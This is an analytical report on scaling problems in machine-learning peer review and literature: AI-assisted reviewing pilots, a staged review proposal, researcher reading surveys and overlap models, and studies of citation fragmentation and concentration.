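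Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) concluded in *How reviewers used LLMs at ICML 2026* that conferences would do better to give reviewers clear examples of acceptable LLM use than to rely on enforcement. ICML 2027 applies the permissive policy to every paper.

### Official AI reviews

A conference or journal that supplies its own AI reviewer can control the model and its instructions. In a pilot for its 2026 meeting, AAAI, another large AI conference, gave papers a labelled AI review, without a score, alongside the human reviews. In July 2026 TMLR began an experiment that gives every submission one AI review, limited to whether the work is sound. AISTATS's *Call for Papers* for 2027 schedules an AI review to be released with the human reviews. CVPR will use AI at several stages in 2027 but will not let it assign scores or make decisions.

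Restricting AI to soundness makes sense because human reviewers miss many errors, and a person can check any error the AI reports. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment in which only one of 79 human reviews found a flaw that researchers had planted in a paper, while GPT-4 could find some such flaws. But an extra AI review saves no time unless the conference asks human reviewers to do less.

Google's Paper Assistant Tool gives authors feedback before they submit, and reviewers never see that feedback. *Making Google’s Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* (Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2026) reports results from earlier surveys of authors. At ICML, 35.4 per cent of respondents with theoretical results said the tool had found a significant gap that took them more than an hour to fix, and 31 per cent of those with experimental results ran new experiments. These respondents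 chose to use the tool and to answer the survey, and the percentages don't show how often the tool raised false alarms. If the repairs are real, though, some papers could avoid a second round of reviewing.

NeurIPS designed its 2026 experiment to measure how AI help affects reviews. For each paper, it randomly assigned participating reviewers to no AI, an open-ended conversation with a language model, or a more guided conversation. Area chairs assess the reviews without knowing which group each came from. NeurIPS records every exchange with its model, so unlike ICML, it can tell who used the help it offered, although reviewers could still secretly consult another model.

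### Full reviews only for finalists

Caps and AI assistance leave the basic process alone, so most full reviews still go to papers that the conference rejects. In November 2026 Arbuzov and colleagues proposed spending a little time on each paper and full reviews only on those likely to get in. For 1,000 submissions, it would work like this:

1. An AI reads every paper and turns back the 200 with the worst problems of presentation or basic reasoning. It does not judge the idea.
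2. The AI summarises each remaining paper in a "gist" that covers the problem, the idea, the claimed result and the evidence. The authors correct and approve it.
3. Each submission has named one of its authors as a "peer". Peers rank gists in random sets of ten, which takes about an hour a set. Twenty different peers rank each gist, for a total of 1,600 hours.
4. The 300 best-ranked papers get three full reviews each, which check that the paper delivers what its gist promises. At two hours a review, this takes 1,800 hours.
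5. The conference combines the rankings with the reviews and accepts 245 papers.

The total is 3,400 hours, compared with 6,000 today. At the size of NeurIPS 2026, the process would take about 104,000 hours instead of 184,000.

The next table shows the simulated decisions. A paper's true quality is again whatever reviewers' opinions of it have in common.

| | Today's process | Staged process |
|---|---|---|
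| Papers in the top 3–10% that get in | 74% | 95.5% |
| Papers in the bottom half that get in | 5% | 0.3% |
| Papers in the top quarter that the conference rejects | 37% | 19% |
| Papers in the top 0.5% that get a talk or spotlight | 37% | 97% |
| Papers in the top 3–10% that get a talk or spotlight they should not | 12% | 15% |

At NeurIPS's 2026 size, the number of top-quarter papers it wrongly rejects would fall from about 2,800 to 1,500. Part of the improvement in talks and spotlights could be achieved without the new process. If today's area chairs simply followed the average score, 66 per cent of the top 0.5 per cent of papers would get a talk or spotlight.

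The measured inputs all describe today's process: NeurIPS's acceptance rates, the correlation of 0.55 between the two committees' scores in 2014, and how much the 2021 committees agreed on talks and spotlights. With these inputs, the model also correctly predicts that two committees would share about half of their accepted papers.

The inputs for the new process are assumed, and nobody has measured them. Arbuzov and colleagues allow two hours for a full review and six minutes for a gist. They also assume that a peer's ranking of a gist, a peer's full review and the AI's verdict are each as accurate as one full review today.

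The result holds even with large errors in those assumptions. If ranking gists is three times as noisy as a full review, 85.8 per cent of papers in the top 3–10 per cent still get in. Peers' judgements have to be six times as noisy before the figure drops to today's 74 per cent. A very poor AI filter does more damage to the very best papers. If it is eight times as noisy as a reviewer, only 93.4 per cent of them get in, compared with 98 per cent today.

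Shared errors are a more serious problem. All twenty peers read the same gist, so if it makes a good paper sound dull, they will probably all rank the paper too low, and averaging their opinions will not help. The full reviews can catch a paper with an exaggerated gist, but they come too late for a good paper that missed the final 300. When Arbuzov and colleagues let readers share part of their error, 81.5 per cent of papers in the top 3–10 per cent got in.

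The savings are also somewhat smaller than they look, because the 3,400 hours exclude the half-hour that authors spend correcting each gist. At NeurIPS's size, these corrections could total 15,000 hours, almost a fifth of the time saved.

The main drawback is that 700 of every 1,000 papers would get no written review. Their authors would receive only the AI's report and, if the paper got past the first step, its average place in the rankings. A student without an experienced supervisor could lose the only expert advice available.

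The proposal also assumes that every submission has an author who is competent to judge other papers. Using authors as peers ensures that there are always enough of them, but authors who cannot explain their own AI-written paper, like most of those TMLR's editor questioned, would be judging other people's. A busy peer could also paste the ten gists into a language model. If many did, the twenty supposedly independent rankings would be nearly identical.

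Astronomers already use something similar. At the ALMA observatory, people who apply for telescope time rank one another's proposals in sets of ten. Over five rounds and more than 8,000 proposals, their rankings varied about as much as expert panellists' scores had before discussion. But a proposal describes future work, while a gist summarises finished work whose evidence is in the full paper. A conference could test how much this difference matters by having authors rank gists alongside the normal reviews and comparing the results before changing any decisions.

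## How much of the literature researchers can read

Surveys suggest that a university researcher reads about 250 articles a year. At that rate, someone who read only NeurIPS papers could have covered 44 per cent of those accepted in 2016, but only 3 per cent of those accepted in 2026. Researchers have to leave the rest to colleagues, and how much their reading overlaps depends on how they choose papers.

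### Surveys of reading

The longest record of how much researchers read comes from Donald King, who began surveying American researchers in 1977, and Carol Tenopir of the University of Tennessee, who later joined him. They ask people how many articles they read in the past month, counting an article only if the reader went beyond the title and abstract into the main text. They also ask how long the most recent reading took, because people remember one recent article better than their average habits.

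The table's figures up to 2012 come from *Scholarly article seeking, reading, and use* (Tenopir, King and colleagues, 2015) and cover science and social science staff at US universities. The 2018 figures come from an international survey, *Seeking, Reading, and Use of Scholarly Articles* (2019). The last column is the product of the two before it.

| Survey | Articles per person per year | Minutes per article | Hours per year |
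|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 150 | 48 | 120 |
| 1993 | 188 | – | – |
| 2005 | 281 | 31 | 145 |
| 2012 | 264 | 31 | 135 |
| 2018 | 239 | 59 | 234 |

Between 1977 and 2005, the number of articles researchers read nearly doubled, but the hours they spent reading rose by only a fifth. They managed this mainly by spending less time on each article. The time per article seems to have stopped falling by 2012, and Tenopir and colleagues suspect that half an hour is about the shortest time in which anyone can usefully read a paper. At that speed, one person would need almost 4,000 hours, or two working years, to read the papers NeurIPS accepted in 2026.

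The jump in average reading time in 2018 is probably not a real change. A few very long readings pulled up the average, while the median rose from 25 minutes in 2012 to 30. The average number of articles read was also well above the median in 2018, at 20 a month compared with 10, which means many researchers read far fewer than 250 a year.

These figures are also self-reported by people who chose to answer. The 2012 survey drew 877 responses, under 8 per cent of the staff at the five universities involved. Scientific American pointed out that the definition of reading leaves out skimming, which may be how researchers get through most new papers.

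No comparable survey of machine-learning researchers seems to exist. The closest is the 2018 survey, which recruited partly through the engineering society IEEE. About a third of its 606 respondents were engineers, and a smaller number were computer scientists. The computer scientists attached more importance to conference proceedings than other groups did, so a question about articles could undercount their reading. However, a third of all the readings were repeat readings, and more than a third were of articles over a year old. Therefore, 250 new papers a year is a high estimate for most people, but it is a convenient round number for a model.

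### Coverage and overlap

Suppose a field publishes *N* papers a year and each researcher reads *c* of them, chosen at random. One researcher covers a share *c*/*N*. The chance that a given paper escapes all of *M* researchers is (1 − *c*/*N*)^*M*, which is very close to e^(−*cM*/*N*) when *N* is large. Together they therefore cover a share

1 − e^(−*cM*/*N*).

The average number of readers per paper is *cM*/*N*. If the number of researchers grows as fast as the number of papers, this average stays the same, and so does the community's joint coverage.

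Overlap behaves differently. Each of the *c* papers that one researcher reads has a chance *c*/*N* of being among those that a second researcher reads, so on average they share

*c*²/*N*

papers. *M* does not appear in this formula, so recruiting more researchers does nothing to restore the overlap.

The next table uses *c* = 250 and takes twelve times arXiv's September submissions as the year's total.

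| | 2016 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers per year | 118,000 | 484,000 |
| Share that one researcher reads | 0.21% | 0.05% |
| Researchers needed to cover 95% of papers | 1,400 | 5,800 |
| Papers that two researchers share | 0.53 | 0.13 |

Fewer than 6,000 people choosing papers at random would together read 95 per cent of everything on arXiv, including physics and mathematics. The number of readers has to grow to maintain coverage, which would have fallen to 52 per cent if the number had stayed at 1,400. Attendance at NeurIPS has grown more slowly than submissions, so papers may have fewer readers on average than they used to, but most papers could lose several readers and still have some left.

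The fall in overlap is the better reason to expect fragmentation. Two people who have read none of the same papers are likely to cite different work and use different names for the same idea, and neither can tell the other what they have missed. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) asserts that citation networks fragment when a literature outgrows its community's ability to synthesise it, and the model provides a plausible mechanism for that claim.

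But nobody reads at random, and any preference that two researchers share, even for catchy titles, raises their expected overlap. Let *p*ᵢ be the chance that a researcher reads paper *i*, so that these chances add up to *c*. Two researchers with the same habits share Σ*p*ᵢ² papers on average, and this sum is smallest when every *p*ᵢ is equal, as in random reading.

A small amount of common reading greatly increases the number of papers two researchers share and only slightly reduces how much of the literature is read. If everyone took 50 of their 250 papers from the same 500 prominent ones and picked the other 200 at random from all 484,000, two researchers would share about five papers, some 40 times as many as if they had picked all 250 at random. The 5,800 readers would together cover 91 per cent of the literature instead of 95.

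Specialisation also raises overlap, but only among people who specialise in the same topic. Two people who each read 250 of the 5,000 papers on a topic share 12 or 13. If a growing field splits into more topics of that size, colleagues within a topic will share as many papers as before, while people in different topics may share almost none. A researcher might never notice the gap between topics, because the people they talk to most have read some of the same papers.

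### How readers choose

How overloaded people feel depends partly on how widely they try to read. In *Anatomy of Scholarly Information Behavior Patterns* (2016), 64 per cent of university staff studied in the US reported being affected by publication overload, compared with 19 per cent in Qatar. Most of the staff in Qatar kept to selected journals and conferences, while those in the US followed several venues and did more work across disciplines.

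Reading only papers from selected conferences no longer keeps the number manageable for machine-learning researchers, so they need a more selective filter. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR accepted 19,800 papers in 2026, about 80 times as many as one person reads in a year, and a second set of reviewers might have chosen many different ones.

*KnowMe Paper Radar* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that ranks new preprints by topic and by the track record of their best-known author, which is known on the day a paper appears. In a test on 10,386 papers from September and October 2026, those with a recognised author were twice as likely to reach the top tenth by early citations. However, adding reputation to a ranking by topic raised the share of these highly cited papers in the ranking's top tenth by only 1.1 percentage points. Using early citations as the measure also favours the tool,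 because a famous name attracts citations whether or not the paper is good.

Popularity among programmers is another early sign of how often a paper will be cited. *GitScholar* (2026) found that reactions on GitHub, where researchers share code, predict citations about as well as the reputation of a paper's authors does. Adding these reactions to academic indicators improved the precision of predictions in the first weeks by 12 percentage points. Early predictions matter because interest in a topic fades quickly. *Paper Espresso* (2026) found that topics in 35 months of AI papers took a median of one month to lose half their popularity.

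Respondents to the 2018 survey had found 34 per cent of the articles they last read by browsing, 29 per cent by searching and 18 per cent through a citation in another publication. Over half of the searches used a general engine such as Google or Google Scholar. According to *Etymo* (2018), citation counts carry the most weight in Google Scholar's ranking, so a new paper starts near the bottom. Readers who search this way, or who follow citations, mostly find papers that others have already found. As a result, researchers still read some of the same papers, but they are less likely to find those that nobody has cited yet.

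Recommendation feeds can instead lead researchers to read different papers. *Scholar Inbox* (2025) describes a daily digest that ranks new papers by each user's interests, and a planner that does the same for conference posters. The feed in *WisPaper* (2025) selects three to five of the 50 to 100 papers that appear each day in a typical arXiv category. Even that is roughly 1,000 papers in a working year, four times what the average researcher reads. People with similar interests will see similar lists, but closely personalised feeds give people in different specialities little reason to read the same paper.

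Large social media accounts show all their followers the same selection of papers. Two of the best known in AI are AK's and Aran Komatsuzaki's, both on X (formerly Twitter). AK posted 9,171 papers between December 2018 and October 2023, about 1,900 a year, so AK's followers have to skip most of them.

### Does promotion raise citations?

Papers that AK and Komatsuzaki post receive more citations than other papers. The posts may not cause the difference, since both choose what to post and may be good at spotting papers that would have been cited more anyway.

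*Tweets to Citations* (Weissburg, Arora et al., 2024) tried to separate the two explanations by pairing each promoted paper with a similar one that neither account had posted. Paired papers came from the same conference or journal and the same year, had closely related abstracts, and had similar numbers of authors with similar citation records. The median number of citations was 24 for AK's papers and 14 for their partners, and 31 for Komatsuzaki's papers and 12 for their partners.

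To check that the promoted papers were not simply better, Weissburg and colleagues looked up conference review scores, which they could find for 939 pairs. The scores did not differ significantly. They also used the scores to adjust their estimate. A post on X should not affect a review score, so if promoted papers score higher, that difference must come from something else, such as quality. Let *Y* be the share of papers that are highly cited and *S* the share that are highly scored, with 1 for promoted papers and 0 for the others. The adjusted effect is

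(*Y*₁ − *Y*₀) − (*S*₁ − *S*₀).

Before the adjustment, promotion raised a paper's chance of being in the most-cited half by 19 percentage points and in the most-cited tenth by 9. The adjustment reduced both effects, but they stayed above zero.

Equal review scores for promoted and other papers can rule out the possibility that promoters picked papers that would have been cited more anyway only if the scores capture the qualities that attract citations. At NeurIPS in 2014, they captured those qualities poorly. A promoter who is good at spotting useful methods could therefore pick papers that go on to be highly cited, even if reviewers had scored them no higher than others.

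Bagchi, Malmi and Grabowicz (2024) studied a broader set of 18,113 computer-science papers, published up to 2017, and counted mentions by anyone on X. They linked being mentioned to 44 more citations over five years, or 58 per cent of the average paper's total. In physics the figure was 7 citations, or 29 per cent. Their method combines a model of how many citations a paper should get with a model of how likely it is to be mentioned, based on its authors, venue, subject and date. The estimate is sound if either model is right, provided the data include everything that affects both mentions and citations. The data do not include a direct measure of how good or exciting a paper is.

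The comparison group is also a problem, because the control variables include the number of followers of the people who mentioned a paper, which is zero for every unmentioned paper. Largely as a result, the second model separated mentioned from unmentioned papers almost perfectly. Few unmentioned papers were therefore comparable to the mentioned ones, so the figure of 44 citations depends heavily on the models' assumptions.

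Choosing at random which papers to promote avoids these problems. *Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion* (Branch, Côté and colleagues, 2024) did this with life-science articles. As Times Higher Education reported, 11 scientists, with about 20,000 followers each on average, each posted one randomly chosen article a month for ten months and did not post four others from the same journal issue. Three years later, the 110 promoted articles had about 12 per cent more citations than the 440 others. The difference could easily be due to chance, and the researchers calculated that they might have needed almost 4,000 articles to be sure.

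Two smaller trials also found no significant effect on citations. In *A randomized controlled trial of social media promotion in neurosurgical publishing*, the 89 promoted articles averaged 5.4 citations after two years, and the 88 others averaged 7.1. In *The impact of Twitter/X promotion on visibility of research articles*, which covered 162 articles, promotion brought more online attention but no clear gain in citations after a year. An earlier trial found that promotion more than doubled citations, but its posts also gave readers free access to the articles.

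None of these trials involved AI papers. Machine-learning researchers use X more than most researchers do, and AK's posts probably reach far more of the people who might cite a paper than a surgical journal's account does. An effect of 70 per cent, as in the comparison of AK's papers with their partners, would be surprising in neurosurgery but is possible in AI. AK could settle the question by listing papers each week and posting a random half of them.

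The best evidence that visibility alone can raise citations comes from arXiv's daily announcements. arXiv lists new papers in the order they arrive, and some authors time their submissions to land at the top. Haque and Ginsparg (2009) found that astrophysics papers in first place had a median citation count 83 per cent higher than papers lower down. For papers that seemed to have landed there by accident, the increase was 44 per cent. The corresponding increases in two areas of theoretical high-energy physics were 38 and 71 per cent.

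Authors who aim for the top of the list may do so with their best papers, which would explain why the full advantage is larger than the accidental one. But the accidental advantage has little to do with quality, and it came from a difference of a few lines in a list that everyone in the field received. A post from an account that much of the field follows could plausibly have as large an effect.

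## Whether citation networks split or concentrate as fields grow

Citation records give little sign that science has split as it has grown. Between 1950 and 2018, papers became more closely connected, and a larger share of their citations went to other fields. It is less clear whether citations have become concentrated on fewer papers, because the answer depends on how researchers treat uncited papers and old classics. The most-cited papers keep their rank longer in large fields than in small ones, but nobody has established how much of that is due to the number of papers.

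### Two hypotheses

If a growing literature leaves researchers with less reading in common, it could fragment into groups of papers that rarely cite each other. But citations could also become more concentrated, because researchers who cannot keep up with new work may fall back on the papers everyone already knows.

Fragmentation and concentration are easy to confuse because good new work could go unnoticed under either, but they would change the citation network in different ways. Under fragmentation, fewer citations pass between groups than expected from the groups' sizes, and it takes more steps to get from a paper in one group to a paper in another. Under concentration, the most-cited papers take a growing share of all citations. This tends to reduce the number of steps between papers, because any two papers that cite the same classic are linked through it.

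A citation network can also split and concentrate at the same time. If a thousand research groups each cited only their own work and one famous paper, every paper would be close to every other in the network, even though no group paid attention to the others. A short average distance between papers therefore does not prove that research groups in a field follow each other's work.

### Measuring fragmentation

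The simplest measure of a split is the share of citations that cross from one group to another, but it means little without the number of groups. With two equal groups, half of all citations would cross if researchers cited at random. With ten, 90 per cent would, because only a tenth of the literature would be in the citing paper's own group.

Modularity takes this into account. Newman and Girvan defined it in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*. Let *e*ᵢᵢ be the share of all citations that link two papers in group *i*. Each citation has two ends, and *a*ᵢ is the share of all these ends that lie in group *i*. If citations ignored the groups, a share *a*ᵢ² would fall inside group *i* by chance. Modularity adds up the excess over chance for all the groups:

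*Q* = Σ(*e*ᵢᵢ − *a*ᵢ²).

*Q* is zero if the groups make no difference to who cites whom, and its maximum is 1. Networks with clear groups usually have a *Q* between 0.3 and 0.7.

The number of groups still affects the result. If *k* equal groups each send a share *x* of their citations to the other groups, the formula becomes *Q* = (1 − *x*) − 1/*k*. The table compares a small field with a larger one that has divided into more topics.

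| | Two equal groups | Ten equal groups |
|---|---|---|
| Citations that cross groups | 20% | 40% |
| Crossing expected by chance | 50% | 90% |
| Actual crossing as a share of expected | 40% | 44% |
| Modularity (*Q*) | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The larger field looks more fragmented when measured by modularity, but its papers cite other groups twice as often. The two fields are about equally well connected compared with chance. Rising modularity in a growing field may therefore mean only that the field has more topics.

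This problem is worse in real studies, because researchers have to define the groups. They often use a program to do this, but such programs find groups even in a completely random network. *Community Structure in Graphs* (2007) adds that if two networks have the same type of structure, the larger one has higher modularity.

Average distance can be measured without defining groups. It is the smallest number of steps between two papers, averaged over many pairs, where a step usually follows one citation in either direction. A few famous papers can provide most of the shortcuts, which is the same weakness as in the example of the thousand groups.

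### Measuring concentration

The usual measure of concentration is the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. Rank the papers from least to most cited, and let *L*(*p*) be the share of all citations that goes to the bottom share *p* of papers. *L*(0.5), for example, is what the less-cited half receives. The coefficient is

*G* = 1 − 2∫₀¹ *L*(*p*) d*p*.

The Gini coefficient is 0 if all papers have the same number of citations and close to 1 if a single paper has nearly all of them. *From Rapid Release to Reinforced Elite* (2025), which found citations more unequally distributed among preprints than among journal articles, warns that very different distributions can have the same coefficient. For example, a field with a few very highly cited papers may have the same coefficient as a field with a great many papers that are rarely or never cited.

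### Denser networks and shorter distances

Jure Leskovec, Jon Kleinberg and Christos Faloutsos tested how networks change as they grow, first in 2005 and then in an extended study. Leskovec, Kleinberg and Faloutsos (2008), in *Graph Evolution*, examined twelve datasets, including two citation networks from arXiv's physics sections. In each one the number of links *e* grew faster than the number of points *n*, roughly as

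*e* ∝ *n*^*a*,

with *a* above 1. An exponent of exactly 1 would mean that the average number of links per paper stayed the same.

In arXiv's section for theoretical high-energy physics, the exponent *a* was 1.68, so each doubling of the number of papers multiplied the citations by 2^1.68, or about 3.2. The data covered 29,555 papers and 352,807 citations between January 1993 and April 2003. In the section for phenomenology, which connects theory with experiments, *a* was 1.56.

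Distances within the networks shrank at the same time. Leskovec and colleagues measured the "effective diameter", the number of steps within which 90 per cent of connected pairs can reach each other. It fell in all their datasets as the networks grew, although earlier models had assumed it would slowly rise. A paper's references are fixed once it is published, so two old papers get closer only when later papers create a path between them. Leskovec and colleagues suggest that later papers do this by citing work from separate areas.

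Some of the extra density comes from gaps in the early data. References to papers from before 1993 point outside the dataset, so the first papers seem to have very few references. To test whether this explained the shrinking distances, the researchers treated their data as if it began in 1995 and got almost the same result. Physicists were also still adopting arXiv during part of the 1990s. As more of them posted papers there, more references would have had a target in the dataset even if nobody had changed how they cited.

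These physics sections are also single specialities, whose members we might expect to stay in touch. *Shorter Distances between Papers over Time are Due to More Cross-Field References* (Varga, 2019) covers the natural sciences as a whole, using Science Citation Index snapshots from between 1950 and 2018. Two papers from the same year were one step apart if they cited the same earlier paper. The average distance between papers fell from 5.33 steps to 3.18, although the number of papers in a snapshot rose from 18,000 to 760,000.

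Citations also spread across subject boundaries. The average share that stayed within a paper's own subdiscipline fell from 29.8 to 18.3 per cent. Growth in the number of subdisciplines could explain some of the early fall, for the reason given in the table above, but that number was fairly stable by the 1990s and the share kept falling. Nearly all pairs of subdisciplines moved closer together.

Boundaries between fields persisted, however. Varga measured how densely the papers around each citation cited one another, and this clustering rose slightly over the whole period. This is probably because researchers who connect two fields form a new field with its own shared literature. Bioinformatics, which connects biology and computing, would be an example.

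Something similar seems to happen when a research area first takes shape. *Declining Modularity of Intellectual Bases During the Emergence of Research Areas* (2026) followed three areas through three-year windows, linking earlier papers that later ones cited together. In higher-order network science, which studies interactions among more than two things at a time, modularity stayed high until the late 2010s, then dropped sharply in the 2018–2020 window. This suggests that new papers had begun to connect separate bodies of work. However, the study covered only three areas, all of which formed successfully, so it cannot show how often growing fields come together rather than split.

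### What longer reference lists can explain

Papers also cite much more than they used to. In Varga's data the average reference list grew from 11 items in 1950 to 35.4 in 2018. *How are academic age, productivity and collaboration related to citing behavior* (2012) found that the number of references per article doubled about every 30 years in all the fields it examined. In mathematics and economics this was because articles got longer, while in astronomy, ecology and robotics authors put more references on each page.

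Longer reference lists could produce both of the main results on splitting. The rise in links per paper is a rise in the average number of references, as long as those references point to papers in the dataset. Each additional reference could also shorten the path between papers.

A rough calculation shows how large the second effect could be. In a random network of *n* papers, where a typical paper shares a reference with *b* others, the average distance is about ln *n* / ln *b*. Setting *b* to 6.3 gives the 1950 distance of 5.33 steps. If *b* had stayed at 6.3 while the number of papers grew to 760,000, the distance would have risen to 7.4. If *b* had grown in proportion to the length of reference lists, to about 20, the distance would have fallen to 4.5. Longer lists could therefore have more than offset a forty-fold growth in papers, even if researchers' interest in other fields had not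 increased.

The actual distance in 2018 was shorter still. To test whether longer reference lists explained the fall, Varga shuffled the links between papers at random while keeping each paper's real number of references and citations. Distances fell faster in the real networks than in the shuffled ones, so longer lists cannot fully explain the fall. The shuffling also left the most-cited papers as highly cited as before, so the rest of the fall must come from who cites whom, which fits the growth in citations between fields.

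Concentration also contributed. When Varga removed the most-cited 0.5 per cent of references from the network, the average distance between papers rose by 6 per cent for 1950 but by 20 per cent for 2018. Papers had come to depend more on highly cited work to connect them, though there were also more direct links between fields.

Simple counts of disciplines are more affected by the growth of reference lists. Times Higher Education's *Growth in interdisciplinarity mapped to mark 150 years of Nature* (2019) reported that a paper's references and citations covered about three times as many disciplines as 50 years earlier. If reference lists doubled in length every 30 years, they would have become 3.2 times as long over those 50 years. Longer lists would normally include more disciplines, though the increase may still reflect wider reading.

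Many of the added references may also matter little to the papers that contain them. *The backbone of science* (2026) used a language model to identify the important citations in several fields. In quantum computing and gravitational-wave research, total citations per paper rose rapidly, while the number of important ones stayed roughly constant. If the model identified them accurately, a network of all citations overstates the growth in intellectual contact.

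The citation evidence counts against a general split, but it does not show that researchers absorb what they cite. An author can add a reference to a neighbouring field in a minute, but reconciling that field's results with their own may take months. Varga similarly notes that a topic can have too many papers for anyone to monitor, even when those papers are well connected.

### The dispute over online access

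In 2008 the sociologist James Evans argued in *Science* that online access had narrowed what researchers cite. According to *Electronic Journals and Changes in Scholarly Article Seeking and Reading Patterns* (2008), Evans found in data on more than 34 million articles that the more of a journal's issues were online, the fewer of its articles were cited. Evans's explanation was that people leafing through a journal come across marginally relevant articles, whereas people searching online skip these and follow links to what others have already cited.

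Larivière, Gingras and Archambault (2008) replied in *The decline in the concentration of citations, 1900–2007* that citations had become less concentrated overall. They counted citations to more than 27 million papers and used three measures of concentration.

The share of papers cited at least once within two years was about half in the early 1970s. By 2005 it had risen to 80 per cent in medicine, 60 per cent in the natural sciences and engineering, and 55 per cent in the social sciences.

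They also calculated the percentage of papers needed to account for 80 per cent of citations. A higher figure means citations are more evenly spread. In medicine it rose from 24 per cent in 1990 to 33 per cent in 2005, and in the natural sciences and engineering from 23 to 28 per cent. Between the 1960s and about 1990, though, citations in both areas had become more concentrated, so the long decline in concentration described in the title was not continuous.

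The third measure, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, is the one Evans had used. It is the sum of the squares of each paper's share of all citations. If *n* papers have equal shares, the index is 1/*n*, so it halves when the number of papers doubles, even if citations remain equally distributed. Its steady fall is therefore the weakest part of the reply. Larivière and colleagues attribute the fall to the exponential growth in papers.

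The two studies also addressed different questions. Evans estimated the effect of putting journals online, while Larivière and colleagues measured the overall trend without including online access in their analysis. Both could be right if online access narrowed citation while something else, such as longer reference lists, widened it by more. But the reply makes it hard to argue that citation across science as a whole was narrowing as journals went online.

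### Uncited papers and old classics

*Uncited articles and their effect on the concentration of citations* (Kozlowski, Andersen and Larivière, 2023) showed that much of the disagreement comes from the method. Researchers can follow the citations that a given year's papers later receive, which automatically includes papers that nobody cites. They can also trace a given year's reference lists back to the papers cited, which leaves out uncited papers unless the researchers add them. The table shows how the Gini coefficient changed between 1980 and 2020 for journals that the Web of Science covered throughout.

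| Method | With uncited papers | Without uncited papers |
|---|---|---|
| Citations that papers later receive | Fell by 5 to 8% | Fell by up to 2.5%, or no change |
| References that papers make | Fell by 5 to 8% | Rose by 4 to 7% |

Evans worked from reference lists, which puts that study in the one cell of the table that shows a rise.

A little algebra shows how the sign can change. Let *u* be the share of papers with no citations and *G*ₑ the Gini coefficient among the rest. The coefficient for all papers is

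*G* = *u* + (1 − *u*)*G*ₑ.

Kozlowski and colleagues found that, excluding self-citations, 34 per cent of papers published in 1980 were still uncited after ten years, compared with 11 per cent of those published in 2010. Suppose that citations became more concentrated among cited papers over the same period, with *G*ₑ rising from 0.50 to 0.55. They would still have become less concentrated across all papers, with the overall coefficient falling from 0.67 to 0.60.

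Kozlowski and colleagues argue for including uncited papers, because journals accepted them and they belong to the scientific record. Including them is right for measuring whether new work gets noticed at all, but it can make a small change look important. The coefficient falls when a paper goes from no citations to one, even though the paper may still have had almost no influence. Longer reference lists will produce many such changes.

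Measuring only the share of citations that goes to the most-cited papers avoids some of this. In the same study, the top 1 per cent of papers consistently received about 10 per cent of the citations that papers gained in their first two years, while the share of the top 10 per cent fell from 50 to 44 per cent. Neither trend is evidence of growing concentration among the most-cited papers.

However, this analysis counted citations for at most ten years after a paper's publication, so it misses the later citations that classics collect. The most-cited article in molecular biology came out in 1976 and has topped its field's list every year since 1982. Nearly all its citations fall outside a ten-year window. Early citations could be spreading more equally across new papers while classics take a larger share of the total.

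Studies with longer windows find growing concentration at the top. In *The narrowing of literature use and the restricted mobility of papers*, Varga (2022) analysed each year's references to papers from the previous three decades. Among papers with more than one citation, concentration rose from 1970 onwards, apart from an interruption in the 1990s, mainly from biochemistry and genetics. The share of papers with at least a few citations also rose steeply from the mid-1990s. The two trends are compatible, and the Gini coefficient fell when the calculation included uncited papers.

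A paper's rank also became easier to predict from its earlier rank. Varga argues that if new citations go to papers in proportion to those they already have, a paper far ahead of the others is unlikely to lose its place by chance. Greater inequality in citations therefore makes rankings more stable even if researchers are as open to new ideas as before.

### Chu and Evans on large fields

Thirteen years after the article on online access, Evans and Johan Chu asked in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021) whether a field's size affects how new ideas spread in it. They used 90.6 million papers from 1960 to 2014 and the 1.8 billion citations among them. The Web of Science sorts these papers into 241 subjects, and they defined a field's size as the number of papers published in it in a year.

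They proposed two reasons why a very large number of papers could hold new ideas back. The first is that overloaded readers and reviewers stop judging each paper on its merits and instead classify it by its relation to work they already know. An idea that fits nothing familiar is then less likely to get published, read or cited. Authors respond by tying their work to famous papers, which adds to those papers' lead in citations.

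The second reason is that new ideas crowd each other out. Chu and Evans compare this to dropping sand on a pile. If the grains fall slowly, one occasionally sets off an avalanche across the whole pile. If they fall fast, many small avalanches start at once and interrupt each other, so none gets far. Similarly, a new paper may need time for its first readers to cite it and for their readers to notice it. When hundreds of other papers arrive in the meantime, readers move on before the idea has spread beyond its own part of the field.

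Their results for electrical and electronic engineering illustrate how citations shifted as that field grew.

| Papers published per year | 10,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations to the top 0.1% of papers | 1.5% | 3.5% | 5.7% |
| Citations to the top 1% | 8.6% | 11.9% | 16.7% |
| Citations to the bottom 50% | 43.7% | just over 20% | just over 20% |

Across all subjects, the list of the 50 most-cited papers also changed less from year to year in larger fields. Chu and Evans compared the order of the list in successive years, using a correlation that is 1 if the order stays the same. It was 0.25 in a field with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in one with 100,000. In very large fields, the most-cited 1 per cent of papers received, on average, as many citations each year as the year before, while those just below received about 17 per cent fewer.

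New papers in large fields were less likely ever to reach the top 0.1 per cent, but those that did got there faster. For papers published in 1980, the estimated median time to get there was nine years in a field with 1,000 papers a year and less than one year in a field with 100,000. This fits the sandpile idea, because crowding should keep out all but the papers that are famous almost from the start. But the comparison is between different fields in a single year, and the largest fields may also be those where researchers hear of new work fastest.

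Chu and Evans scored papers for "disruption". A paper scores above zero if later work tends to cite it without also citing the papers it built on, as if it had replaced them. The share of papers scoring above zero fell from 49 per cent in fields with 1,000 papers a year to 13 per cent in fields with 100,000.

The disruption result is the least secure of these. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation and is confounded by shifts* (2024) estimates that the number of links in the citation network grows by about 5 per cent a year, because there are more papers and reference lists are longer, and argues that this growth biases the score. Authors with longer reference lists who cite a new paper are more likely to cite one of its sources too, which lowers the new paper's score even if it is no less original than earlier work.

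Some of the other results could also arise from size alone. A top-50 list covers 5 per cent of a year's output in a field with 1,000 papers but only 0.05 per cent in a field with 100,000, so the papers on it are far more exceptional in the larger field. Chance matters less for papers with many citations. A paper that averages 16 citations a year will typically vary by about 4, or 25 per cent, while one that averages 1,600 will vary by about 40, or 2.5 per cent. The list would therefore change more from year to year in a small field, even if researchers in both fields behaved identically.

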